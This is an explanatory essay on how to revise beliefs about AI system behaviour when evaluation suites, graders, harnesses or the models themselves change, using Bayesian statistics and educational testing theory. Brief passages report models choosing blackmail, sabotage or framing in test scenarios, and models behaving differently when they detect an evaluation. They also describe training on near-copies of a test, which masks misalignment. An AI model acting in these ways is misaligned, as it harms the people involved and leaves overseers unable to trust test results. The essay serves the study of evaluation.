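# Updating beliefs about AI system behaviour when the test suite changes

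## What a test result says, and what can change

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system an input and applies a scoring rule to what it does. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run evaluations to find out what a system can do and how often it does things it should not, such as lying to a user or helping to plan a crime. A test suite is the set of tasks or scenarios, with their scoring rules, that an evaluator uses for one of these purposes.

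Test suites rarely stay the same for long. Evaluators repair faulty questions, replace easy tasks with harder ones once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and adopt new software that gives the models more time or better tools. After each revision, they have older results and no obvious rule for how to use them. Discarding those results wastes evidence that was expensive to collect, but combining them with the new ones can produce a number that doesn't describe performance on any version of the suite. Probability theory, statistics and the theory of educational testing are all relevant to this problem.

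### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names the parts of an evaluation. An item (Anthropic's word is "task") is a single question, job or scenario with a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which can be a few lines of code, another AI model or a person, scores the attempt. The harness is the software between the model and the items. It gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools and records what it does. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps with tools, has to book a flight. It may finish with a message saying that it succeeded, but a careful grader ignores the message and checks the database for the reservation.

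The outcome is what the system did on the items and the score it got. The set-up is everything that determines what the outcome means: the items and their scoring, the harness, the time limits, the prompts, and how the evaluator chose these tests.

A score is hard to interpret without its set-up. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark (a shared test suite). If both ran in one harness with the same budget, the gap is evidence about the models under that harness. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the gap is evidence about two combinations of model and software, and the weaker model might well be in the better combination. Smaller details of the set-up can also affect results. Identical model weights can give different outputs on different serving software, and a simple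 grader records a failure when a provider's content filter blocks a request before it reaches the model.

A test result also depends on the grader. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a model shows some behaviour, such as refusing a request. They point out that if the grader's verdicts vary from run to run, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the model.

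### From a score to a claim

People run 100 scenarios to learn about more than those 100 scenarios. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps from a score to a broader conclusion. A system's score of 15 out of 20 on Mathematical Olympiad problems is a measurement. Interpreting that score as proficiency in competition algebra is an evaluation, in the paper's narrower sense of the word. "The system reasons about mathematics as well as a human" is a claim. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for its intended use. It therefore belongs to the step from score to claim, and the same 15 out of 20 can support one claim fairly well (the system will cope with linear algebra exercises from a textbook) and another badly. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured.

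More testing of the same kind does not close the gap between what a test measures and what it is meant to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site. The benchmark passes every internal check, and its rankings barely change when it is rerun. But the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions rather than coding ability. A thousand more items from the site would only make that measurement more precise.

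With tests of misbehaviour, the main worry is often that the test differs from ordinary use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses the term external validity for whether test results carry over to real conditions. It warns that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation. Some models' outputs mention the possibility of a test, but behaviour may also shift when the output doesn't mention it. An evaluator who writes another thousand scenarios with the same cues will know the rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios very precisely, but may learn hardly anything about the rate in ordinary use.

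Salaudeen and colleagues conclude from gaps like these that a measurement can support a narrower claim even when it fails to support a grand one, so they see no reason to discard it. Likewise, revising the test suite may show that an old score never justified the broad claim people drew from it but still supports a narrower one.

### Four ways for a score to move

Suppose a system's rate of misbehaviour rose from 5% in spring to 20% in autumn. Several different events could explain the rise, and the two percentages do not show which occurred.

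The least interesting possibility is a new result from an unchanged suite. The evaluator runs the same items again, or new ones of the same kind, and the score changes because models produce their outputs partly at random and because any score from a finite sample depends partly on which items were drawn.

The evaluator may also have added or corrected test items. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations behind published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After these problems were fixed, and with a less constrained harness, the same model scored 95%. Many of the earlier failures reflected problems with the benchmark,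 but it is hard to tell how many from the two scores because the harness changed along with the grading.

A score can change even when every test item stays the same, because the harness, the time allowed, the tools or the realism of the scenario may have changed. Inspect Evals is a public library of evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute helped to create. Its guide, *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, gives an example with illustrative figures. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The evaluator then upgrades the library and gets 95.5% from GPT-5, but the upgrade also raised the time limit on each item to six minutes. When GPT-4o runs again under the new limit, it scores 92.0%, which reduces the gap from 4.6 points to 3.5. The standard errors are four to six points, so there may be no improvement at all. Each evaluation in the library has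 a version number that goes up whenever a change could affect scores, which gives evaluators some warning.

The last possibility is that the AI system itself has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a provider can change a deployed model, including fine-tuning it, storing its weights at lower precision to save money, rewriting its standing instructions, and training it further. Customers are often not told. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored hosted models for small shifts in the probabilities they assign to words, and reports 37 suspected changes across 29 access points and seven providers. Of these, 34 were in models with openly downloadable weights, where users might expect the most stability. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers that they could not share details. This matters for testing because,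 as *Silent Updates* (2026) notes, the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using.

The boundary between the conditions and the system is partly a matter of choice. Rewriting a system prompt changes the conditions if the claim is about the bare model, but it changes the system if the claim is about the product, which includes the prompt. Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to declare this boundary before they compare anything. This advice seems right, because until they do, there is no fact about which kind of change occurred.

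### The running example

An evaluator wants to know how often a system misbehaves when it has the opportunity. She writes 100 scenarios by a fixed recipe, and the system misbehaves in 4 of them. She writes 100 more by the same recipe, and it misbehaves in 5. Then a colleague redesigns the suite, and the system misbehaves in 20 of 100 scenarios from the new suite.

Bayesian statistics is a standard way to turn such counts into degrees of belief. It starts from a prior, which spreads belief over the possible rates of misbehaviour before any results come in. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally credible. Statisticians write it as Beta(1,1). In general, Beta(a,b) is a distribution over proportions with mean a/(a+b), and it narrows as a and b grow. Few evaluators think a 90% rate is as credible as a 3% one, but the uniform prior is easy to state,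 and 100 results are enough to remove most of its influence.

The next quantity is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed result if the rate has a particular value. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of exactly 4 cases in 100 is about 18%. If the true rate is 20%, the chance is about three in a million. For any rate θ, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁴(1−θ)⁹⁶. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the name an unfortunate choice. It misleads beginners because the likelihood of a rate is not the probability that the rate is correct.

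To get that probability one needs Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The left side is the posterior, the degree of belief in H after conditioning on E (taking E as true). The right side multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, so that the new degrees of belief sum to 1. Here the prior is flat, so only the likelihood affects how credible one rate is relative to another, and a rate of 5% ends up about 57,000 times as credible as a rate of 20%. Over the whole range of rates, the posterior is again a Beta curve, with the number of cases of misbehaviour added to a and the number of scenarios without any added to b. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this calculation for evaluations with few items.

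After the first batch, the posterior is therefore Beta(5,97), with a mean of 5/102, or 4.9%. This is a little above the raw 4% because the uniform prior acts like one imaginary case of misbehaviour and one of good behaviour. Using this posterior as the prior for the second batch gives Beta(10,192), with a mean of 4.95%. The mean has hardly changed, but the distribution is narrower.

Nothing in the arithmetic stops the evaluator from going on in the same way with the redesigned suite.

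| Evidence | Posterior | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100, original recipe | Beta(5,97) | 4.9% |
| 9 of 200, original recipe | Beta(10,192) | 4.95% |
| 20 of 100, redesigned suite alone | Beta(21,81) | 20.6% |
| 29 of 300, everything pooled | Beta(30,272) | 9.9% |

The pooled figure of 9.9% describes neither suite. Its range is also too narrow, since the pooled curve puts 95% of its weight between about 7% and 14%, which excludes the separate estimates for both suites (4.95% and 20.6%). The figure also depends on how many scenarios each suite happens to contain. If the redesigned suite had contained 1,000 scenarios and produced misbehaviour at the same 20% rate, pooling would have given 17.5%, even though the system was the same.

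The error comes from the likelihood, not Bayes' rule. The likelihood assumed a single rate of misbehaviour across all 300 scenarios. That was reasonable for the first 200, which shared a recipe, but the evaluator never had any reason to assume it for the other 100. She also left out part of her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that conditioning requires the evidence to be everything one has just learned. She learned that the system misbehaved 20 times in 100 and that the suite was different, but she put only the count into the calculation.

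What she should do instead depends on why the rate went up. If the redesigned scenarios offer stronger temptations, nine in 200 is still a good basis for estimating how often the system misbehaves under milder ones, and she now has a separate rate for each situation. If the old scenarios were so artificial that the system behaved well because it detected a test, the count of nine is accurate but was always a poor guide to ordinary use. If the old grader missed misbehaviour that the new one catches, the count is wrong, but she can rescore the saved transcripts. If the provider updated the system between the two suites, her 200 old results come from the earlier version. She could compromise by giving each old result a fraction of its full weight, but she would still need a reason for choosing that fraction.

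There is no agreed procedure for updating beliefs about an AI system when its test suite changes. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists among the open questions how to compare or combine results from different evaluations, and how far any of them generalise beyond the test setting. The evaluator with 200 old scenarios and 100 new ones has to decide which old results still count as evidence, and what they are evidence for.

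## New results from an unchanged suite

The evaluator's simplest option is to keep her suite unchanged and collect more results from it. She can run the same 100 scenarios again or write another 100 by the same recipe. How much she learns depends on which she chooses and on what has happened to the suite and the system in the meantime.

### When pooling is justified

When the evaluator counted 9 cases of misbehaviour in 200 scenarios, she treated two batches as one sample. In doing so, she judged the results to be what statisticians call exchangeable, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability she gives them. Misbehaviour in scenarios 3, 18, 40 and 77 is then as probable as misbehaviour in scenarios 1 to 4, so only the number of cases matters.

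The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved what follows from such a judgement. Suppose that each result is a yes or a no and that the sequence could go on indefinitely. Then, in the form that *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives, the probability of a particular list of n results with s cases of misbehaviour is

P(list) = ∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dF(θ).

Here θ is the long-run rate of misbehaviour and F is a distribution of belief over its possible values. Anyone who judges the results exchangeable must therefore reason as if there were one unknown rate, with the results independent given that rate. This is the model behind the Beta calculations for the first 200 scenarios. The theorem is useful because it replaces an abstract assumption about rates with a question the evaluator can answer, namely whether shuffling the results would lose her any information.

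If she treats the results as exchangeable, she can learn about the 101st from the first 100. She could not if she treated them as simply independent, as Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. They also stress that exchangeability expresses what a person knows, not a physical property of whatever produces the data. In their example, an urn holds an unknown mix of white and coloured balls. Nobody chose the mix at random, but a person who sees no information in the order of the draws reasons as though someone had.

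Learning something new about the set-up can therefore end exchangeability even when every result stays the same. If the evaluator learns that the provider updated the system between her two batches, she can no longer treat results from the two batches as interchangeable.

She may still be able to shuffle within each batch. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) describes this weaker condition, partial exchangeability, in which group membership matters but order does not. Each group then has its own rate, and a joint prior over the rates determines how much results from one group affect the estimate for another. De Finetti regarded this as a form of reasoning by analogy, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016). Partial exchangeability is also the natural starting point for the redesigned suite, where the 200 old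 scenarios and the 100 new ones each form a group.

### These items and the population behind them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that a percentage from a test suite can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the suite. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

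For generalized accuracy, the variance of a mean score from n items with k runs each is

item variance / n + run variance / (nk).

Item variance measures how much the system's chance of misbehaving differs between scenarios, and run variance measures how much the outcome differs between runs of the same scenario. The formula is a simple case of generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply to AI benchmarks in *AI Measurement Science*.

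Suppose that the system misbehaves 65% of the time in one scenario in 13 and never in the others. Its overall rate is 5%, the item variance is 0.03 and the run variance is 0.0175. With 100 scenarios and one run of each, the variance of the mean is 0.0475/100, and the standard error (its square root) is 2.2 percentage points. Running each scenario ten times only reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, because it divides the run variance by ten but leaves the item variance unchanged.

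| Design | Attempts | Standard error for these items | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, 1 run each | 100 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 scenarios, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 scenarios, unlimited runs | – | 0 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 1,000 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |

Repeated runs are worth the money if the evaluator cares only about these 100 scenarios, because the item variance then drops out. If she wants to know about scenarios of this kind in general, she should spend the money on new ones. She should not count ten runs of 100 scenarios as 1,000 exchangeable results, because after one case of misbehaviour, the chance of misbehaviour in the next run of the same scenario is 65%, against 5% for a fresh scenario. Ignoring this would give her a standard error of 0.7 points when the true figure is 1.8.

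Some repetition is still useful, because one run per scenario reveals only the sum of the two variances. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeats of the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a better estimate for the table problems therefore needs more questions.

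According to the summary, the usual formula for error bars (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data.

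All of this treats items as independent draws from the population, but benchmark items often come in clusters. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. A model that does well in mathematics will probably do well in physics, so the questions provide less information than the same number of independent questions would. For six small models, treating all answers as independent gave 95% margins of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Treating subjects as exchangeable within four broad domains, and questions as exchangeable within subjects, gave margins of 3.3 to 5.3 points.

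Part of this increase comes from the method, which uses a deliberately cautious bound. With the normal multiplier that most evaluators use, the same variance estimates would give margins of about 2.4 to 3.8 points, still several times the naive figure. But the uncertainty about the subjects disappears if the goal is to estimate the score on the full benchmark rather than on the wider population. A random sample of 2,000 of the questions is enough to estimate that score to within 2.8 points with 95% confidence, according to Lin and colleagues' formula.

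Even a very large sample of test results does not close the gap between the test and a broader claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this gap to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Reynolds sees the same problem in a benchmark of legal questions that come with their source texts. Success could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at questions with supplied texts, or just familiarity with questions of that sort. These explanations lead to the same predictions for every item in the benchmark, but to different predictions for a research request that requires finding the current law.

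In Bayesian terms, each result the recipe can produce is as likely under one rival hypothesis as under the other. Suppose one hypothesis is that the system misbehaves in 5% of tempting situations, and the other is that it misbehaves in 5% of those that look like these tests and 30% of the rest. If the recipe only produces scenarios that look like these tests, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether the evaluator runs 100 or 100,000 of them. The evaluator's relative confidence in the two hypotheses has to come from something other than these results.

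### Saturation

A suite can lose value as evidence even if it doesn't change, for example because models get better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its results no longer distinguish the top models statistically and those models are close to the highest performance the benchmark seems to allow. From the scores of the top five models, they calculate an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that noise could easily account for the whole gap.

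They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. Twenty-nine scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items tended to be less saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate standard errors. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, so to stop the largest from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items. If the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 93%, the benchmark's saturation index is 0.89 (high) by their method but 0.03 (low) with the full 1,000 questions. When they used the full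 number of items instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

Tests of misbehaviour saturate when the rate of misbehaviour is low. If a system behaves well in all 100 scenarios, the result is strong evidence against a rate of 20%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The probability of a clean record is 90% at one in 1,000 and 99% at one in 10,000. For a system in very wide use, the tenfold difference in rates could matter a great deal. Earlier results remain accurate after the suite saturates, so a failure recorded two years ago still stands.

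### Leaked items and training towards the test

Contamination, the leak of test items into a model's training data, changes what a score means. If a model saw 30 of a suite's 100 questions in training and answers all of them correctly, but gets only 60% of the others right, it scores 72%. Repeat runs will confirm that this is its true accuracy on the suite, but its accuracy on unseen questions of the same kind is 60%. For this model, the leaked questions are no longer exchangeable with unseen ones. They still are for older models whose training ended before the leak, so the same item can be good evidence about one model and poor evidence about its successor.

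Internal checks do not catch this contamination, as with the coding benchmark built from a tutorial site, so some evaluators hide their test items. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that keeps its evaluation datasets away from developers. Other evaluators release part of a suite and keep the rest private, or write new items to detect memorisation. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 160 public tasks and 80 private ones. The models tested scored about the same on both sets. If future models do much better on the public tasks, contamination will be an obvious possible explanation, because the two sets started out equally hard.

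Keeping a test set private does not prevent saturation, because models can also raise their scores by becoming more capable. Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets made little difference to saturation, although only 8 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

A developer can also train a model on cases that resemble the test without using any of its items. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic did this. The test placed a model in fictional scenarios where it had a strong goal and could achieve it by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

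The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined the opportunity to misbehave. The rate fell only to 15%. They then produced better transcripts by giving the assistant extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant reasoned about the model's values more often, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

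A different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, gave the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much data. The model trained on it also did better on the audits. So the two models had almost the same low score on the same suite, but the score was better evidence of good behaviour for the second model.

Bayes' rule explains the difference. Suppose a rate of 1% has a probability of 0.9 if a model behaves well in general and 0.1 if it does not. Observing that rate multiplies the odds of good general behaviour by nine. After training on near-copies of the test, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, and the same observation would hardly change the odds. These numbers are invented, but the audit results suggest a change in this direction. The evaluator needs to know the model's training history to interpret the score, and cannot get it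 from the suite. The evidence comes from one developer, mostly from its small and medium-sized models, and the audits are also a finite set of tests.

Developers can preserve some of a test's value by deciding in advance what to keep out of training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents looked for ways to fix misbehaviour in other models. For each failure, the experimenters improved a model against one set of tests and held back another set that probed the same underlying mechanism with a different scenario, subject or format. For power-seeking, the held-back tests used different games from the same benchmark. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads), they used a setting where the model uses tools. The experimenters also ran open-ended audits in which another model generated new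 scenarios. An improvement that appears in all of these is much less likely to be due to the particular form of the test.

### One suite, successive releases

An unchanged suite is best used to compare successive versions of a system. Because the items and scoring stay fixed, the evaluator can attribute any difference larger than chance would explain to the system. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of openly available chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Every model received the same 200 items from each benchmark, with three different prompts, making 180 evaluations in total.

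Scores changed by an average of 8.00 points from one generation to the next, ignoring direction. To see how much of this could be chance, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models whose underlying accuracy never changed, and found an average difference of 2.22 points. Their simulation treated the three prompts as independent, which they are not, since each uses the same items. Even if the extra prompts added no information, the expected difference would rise only by a factor of √3, to about 3.8 points. Chance in the choice of items therefore cannot plausibly explain the whole change.

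Of the changes, 47.5% were falls. The average also does not show the large differences between the families, which readers can calculate from the published scores.

| Family | Mean change per generation, ignoring direction | Falls, out of 10 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 points | 7 |
| Yi | 8.6 points | 3 |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | 5 |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | 4 |

Mistral's scores moved little more than chance would predict. Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%. Of the 40 changes, 15 were smaller than five points and four were larger than 20. An old score was often a decent guide to the next generation but occasionally a very poor one, and the old score alone was not enough to tell which.

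Fan and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a score still holds for a new release without measuring again. That seems right for these models, but the study does not identify what caused the changes. New generations differed in training data, fine-tuning and text processing, and some were also larger. Model size alone cannot explain the changes, since scores still changed by an average of 7.68 points where size stayed constant. The researchers did not check for contamination, but scores often fell, which suggests that leaked test items were not generally raising them.

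Even when only the system has changed, a fixed test set-up may suit one generation of models better than the next. This set-up cut every answer off at 64 tokens (word fragments), and one of the three prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. A new model that tends to give longer explanations could lose marks without being any less truthful. The benchmarks were also mostly adapted versions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters, so the 8-point figure is not a general rate of change that applies to the large commercial systems.

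If the provider updates the system in the running example, the old count of 9 in 200 is at most a starting guess for the new version. The evaluator still has the 200 scenarios, and if they have not leaked into the new version's training data, she can rerun them to see whether the rate has changed.

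## Learning how the tests were made and chosen: probability theory

An evaluator sometimes learns something new about her tests but not about the system. She may find a mistake in the grading script, or hear from a developer that a reported pass was the best of several attempts. The old result stays the same, but she may have to draw a different conclusion from it.

### The set-up inside the likelihood

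The calculations for the first 200 scenarios had no symbol for the set-up. With e for the set-up and x for the outcome, Bayes' rule becomes

p(behaviour | x, e) ∝ p(behaviour | e) × p(x | behaviour, e),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The set-up now appears twice on the right. The term p(behaviour | e) is what the evaluator believes about the system if she knows how the tests work but has seen no results. The term p(x | behaviour, e) is the likelihood, which now depends on the tests as well as on the system.

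Learning how the tests were set up usually doesn't change p(behaviour | e). A grading script is as likely to contain a mistake if the system is good as if it is bad, so finding one is not evidence either way. But finding it can greatly change the likelihood, and therefore how strongly each result graded by that script counts as evidence.

An evaluator is testing a system that is either sound, meaning it behaves well in the situations she cares about, or unsound. She considers the two equally probable. Sound systems pass her test with probability 0.9 and unsound ones with probability 0.3, so after a pass her belief that the system is sound is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. She then discovers that faulty grading let unsound systems pass with probability 0.6. Her belief falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, although nobody has run the system again. She would have reached the same figure if she had known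 about the fault from the start.

The grading fault weakens the evidence from the pass but does not count against the system. The pass still favours "sound", by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If the fault made unsound systems pass as often as sound ones, the pass would provide no evidence either way, and her belief would return to its starting value of 0.5. The fault also makes a failure weaker evidence that the system is unsound. With good grading, a failure would have reduced her belief that the system is sound to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. With faulty grading, it would have reduced her belief to 20%, because sound systems still fail one time in ten but unsound systems fail less often than before.

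In the running example, suppose that the old grader detected only one case of misbehaviour in four and never raised a false alarm. If the true rate is θ, the chance of a recorded case is θ/4, and the likelihood of 9 cases in 200 changes from θ⁹(1−θ)¹⁹¹ to (θ/4)⁹(1−θ/4)¹⁹¹. With the uniform prior, the mean rate rises from 4.95% to 19.8%, close to the 20.6% from the redesigned suite. The old results still count, but they carry less weight, because they now give a standard deviation of 6.1 points, against 4.0 points for only 100 new scenarios. The close match doesn't prove that the old grader missed cases, since stronger temptations in the new scenarios would explain the two counts equally well. To distinguish the two explanations, she would have to check the grader on some old transcripts.

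The rule that e alone is not evidence about the system has exceptions. Suppose an institute orders its hardest suite for 60% of the systems that turn out to be unsound and 20% of those that turn out to be sound, because its staff act on early warning signs. Anyone who knows this and learns that a system is getting the hardest suite should lower their belief that it is sound from 0.5 to 0.25 before seeing any results. Similarly, if the colleague redesigned the evaluator's suite because the system had done something odd in ordinary use, the redesign is itself evidence, so the evaluator should ask him why he made the change.

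### A fault that is only suspected

Often the evaluator only suspects a fault. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the grading is faulty. Her belief after a pass should depend on when she made that judgement.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound system passes the test with probability 0.9. She is unsure whether an unsound system passes with probability 0.3 or 0.6, and gives each figure a probability of 0.5. If she made that 50/50 judgement before seeing the result, she can average the likelihoods. An unsound system then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45, so after a pass the probability that the system is sound is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45) = 0.667. If she made the judgement after seeing the pass and took the pass into account, she should instead average the posteriors for the two figures, which gives 0.5 × 0.75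 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675.

The two answers differ because a pass is some evidence of faulty grading. Half of all systems are sound, so the overall pass rate is 60% with good grading and 75% with faulty grading. An evaluator who thinks faulty grading is 50% likely before seeing a pass should raise that estimate to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.60), or 55.6%, afterwards. Weighting the two posteriors by 55.6% and 44.4% gives 0.667 again. An evaluator whose estimate is 50% after seeing the pass must have started at about 44%.

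The gap is tiny here, but it can be large. If a working grader never passed an unsound system and a faulty one always did, the 50% would give 0.64 in one case and 0.74 in the other. It is easy to count a high score twice by becoming suspicious because it looks too good, settling on 50%, and then putting that number into the first formula.

Averaging posteriors in this way is an instance of a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, discusses a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. When she hears the voice she becomes 90% sure that it is Gielgud, but she couldn't describe what it was in the sound that convinced her. She therefore has no sentence on which to condition. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probabilities themselves:

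new p(H) = Σ new p(Eᵢ) × old p(H | Eᵢ),

where the Eᵢ are the possible cases (here, the two actors) and H is any other hypothesis. An evaluator who skims a grader's logs and comes away thinking that something may be wrong with it is in much the same position as the listener.

The rule is correct only if a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity holds: the experience may change the probability of each case, but not the probability of H within a case. Hearing the voice changes the listener's opinion about who is reading, but not her opinion about whether Gielgud, if he is the reader, ever loved Vivien Leigh. The evaluator meets the condition if she has only read the grader's code. If she has also found a lie in this system's transcripts that the grader missed, she has learned something about the system itself, and 0.675 is too favourable to it.

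A fault in a shared grader affects every result that went through it, so the evaluator can't correct for it one result at a time. Suppose the system passes ten tests, and the results are independent once we know whether the grader is faulty. With a prior 50% chance of a fault affecting all ten, the chance that the system is unsound is about 0.9%. If she used the averaged figure of 0.45 for each test, as though each had its own independent chance of a grader fault, she would get 0.1%. She has to recompute from the recorded outcomes, which is one reason to keep them.

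### Cox's two instruments

Bayesians account for the set-up automatically once e is in the formula. Statisticians who judge methods by how often they go wrong in the long run need a further principle to do this. The standard argument for that principle comes from *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958). The usual illustration uses weighing machines, as in *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (Mayo, 2017).

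Suppose a fair coin decides whether an object is weighed on a coarse scale or a fine one. Readings on both scales centre on the true value, with a much larger standard deviation on the coarse scale, and the statistician knows which scale she used. She wants to test whether the true value is zero, with a 5% chance of rejecting zero when it is correct. The obvious procedure is to reject zero when the reading exceeds 1.64 times that scale's standard deviation.

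Another procedure performs better in the long run. It raises the alarm at 1.28 standard deviations on the coarse scale and at 5 on the fine scale. False alarms then occur 10% of the time on the coarse scale and almost never on the fine one, so the average rate is still 5%. If the true value is one coarse standard deviation above zero, this procedure detects it about 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the obvious one.

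Cox accepts this procedure for someone who only wants a rule with certain long-run properties, though he doubts that these are sensible properties to want. He rejects it for someone who wants to learn from the data she has. If she got a coarse reading, she would be reporting a stronger result than the coarse scale can support, just because the coin might have sent her to the fine one. Cox would instead calculate error rates for the instrument that produced the reading, an approach now known as the conditionality principle. The justification is that which scale she used has nothing to do with the true value. Ronald Fisher called such a part of the data an ancillary statistic, and it plays the same role here as a set-up that leaves p(behaviour | e) unchanged.

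Evaluators can run into this problem without noticing. Suppose a testing programme sends half its systems to human experts and half to a crude keyword grader, and advertises an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A customer whose system went to the keyword grader needs that grader's false-alarm rate, not the programme's average.

Statisticians long thought that the principle implied the much stronger likelihood principle, under which error rates are irrelevant once the data have been collected. Mayo argues that this does not follow and has published what she regards as a disproof. If she is right, an evaluator can follow Cox's advice about the scales and still care about error rates.

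Cox's example depends on the coin, which makes the choice of scale independent of the object being weighed. The case is very different when somebody sees the results before deciding which to report.

### Three prisoners and a guard

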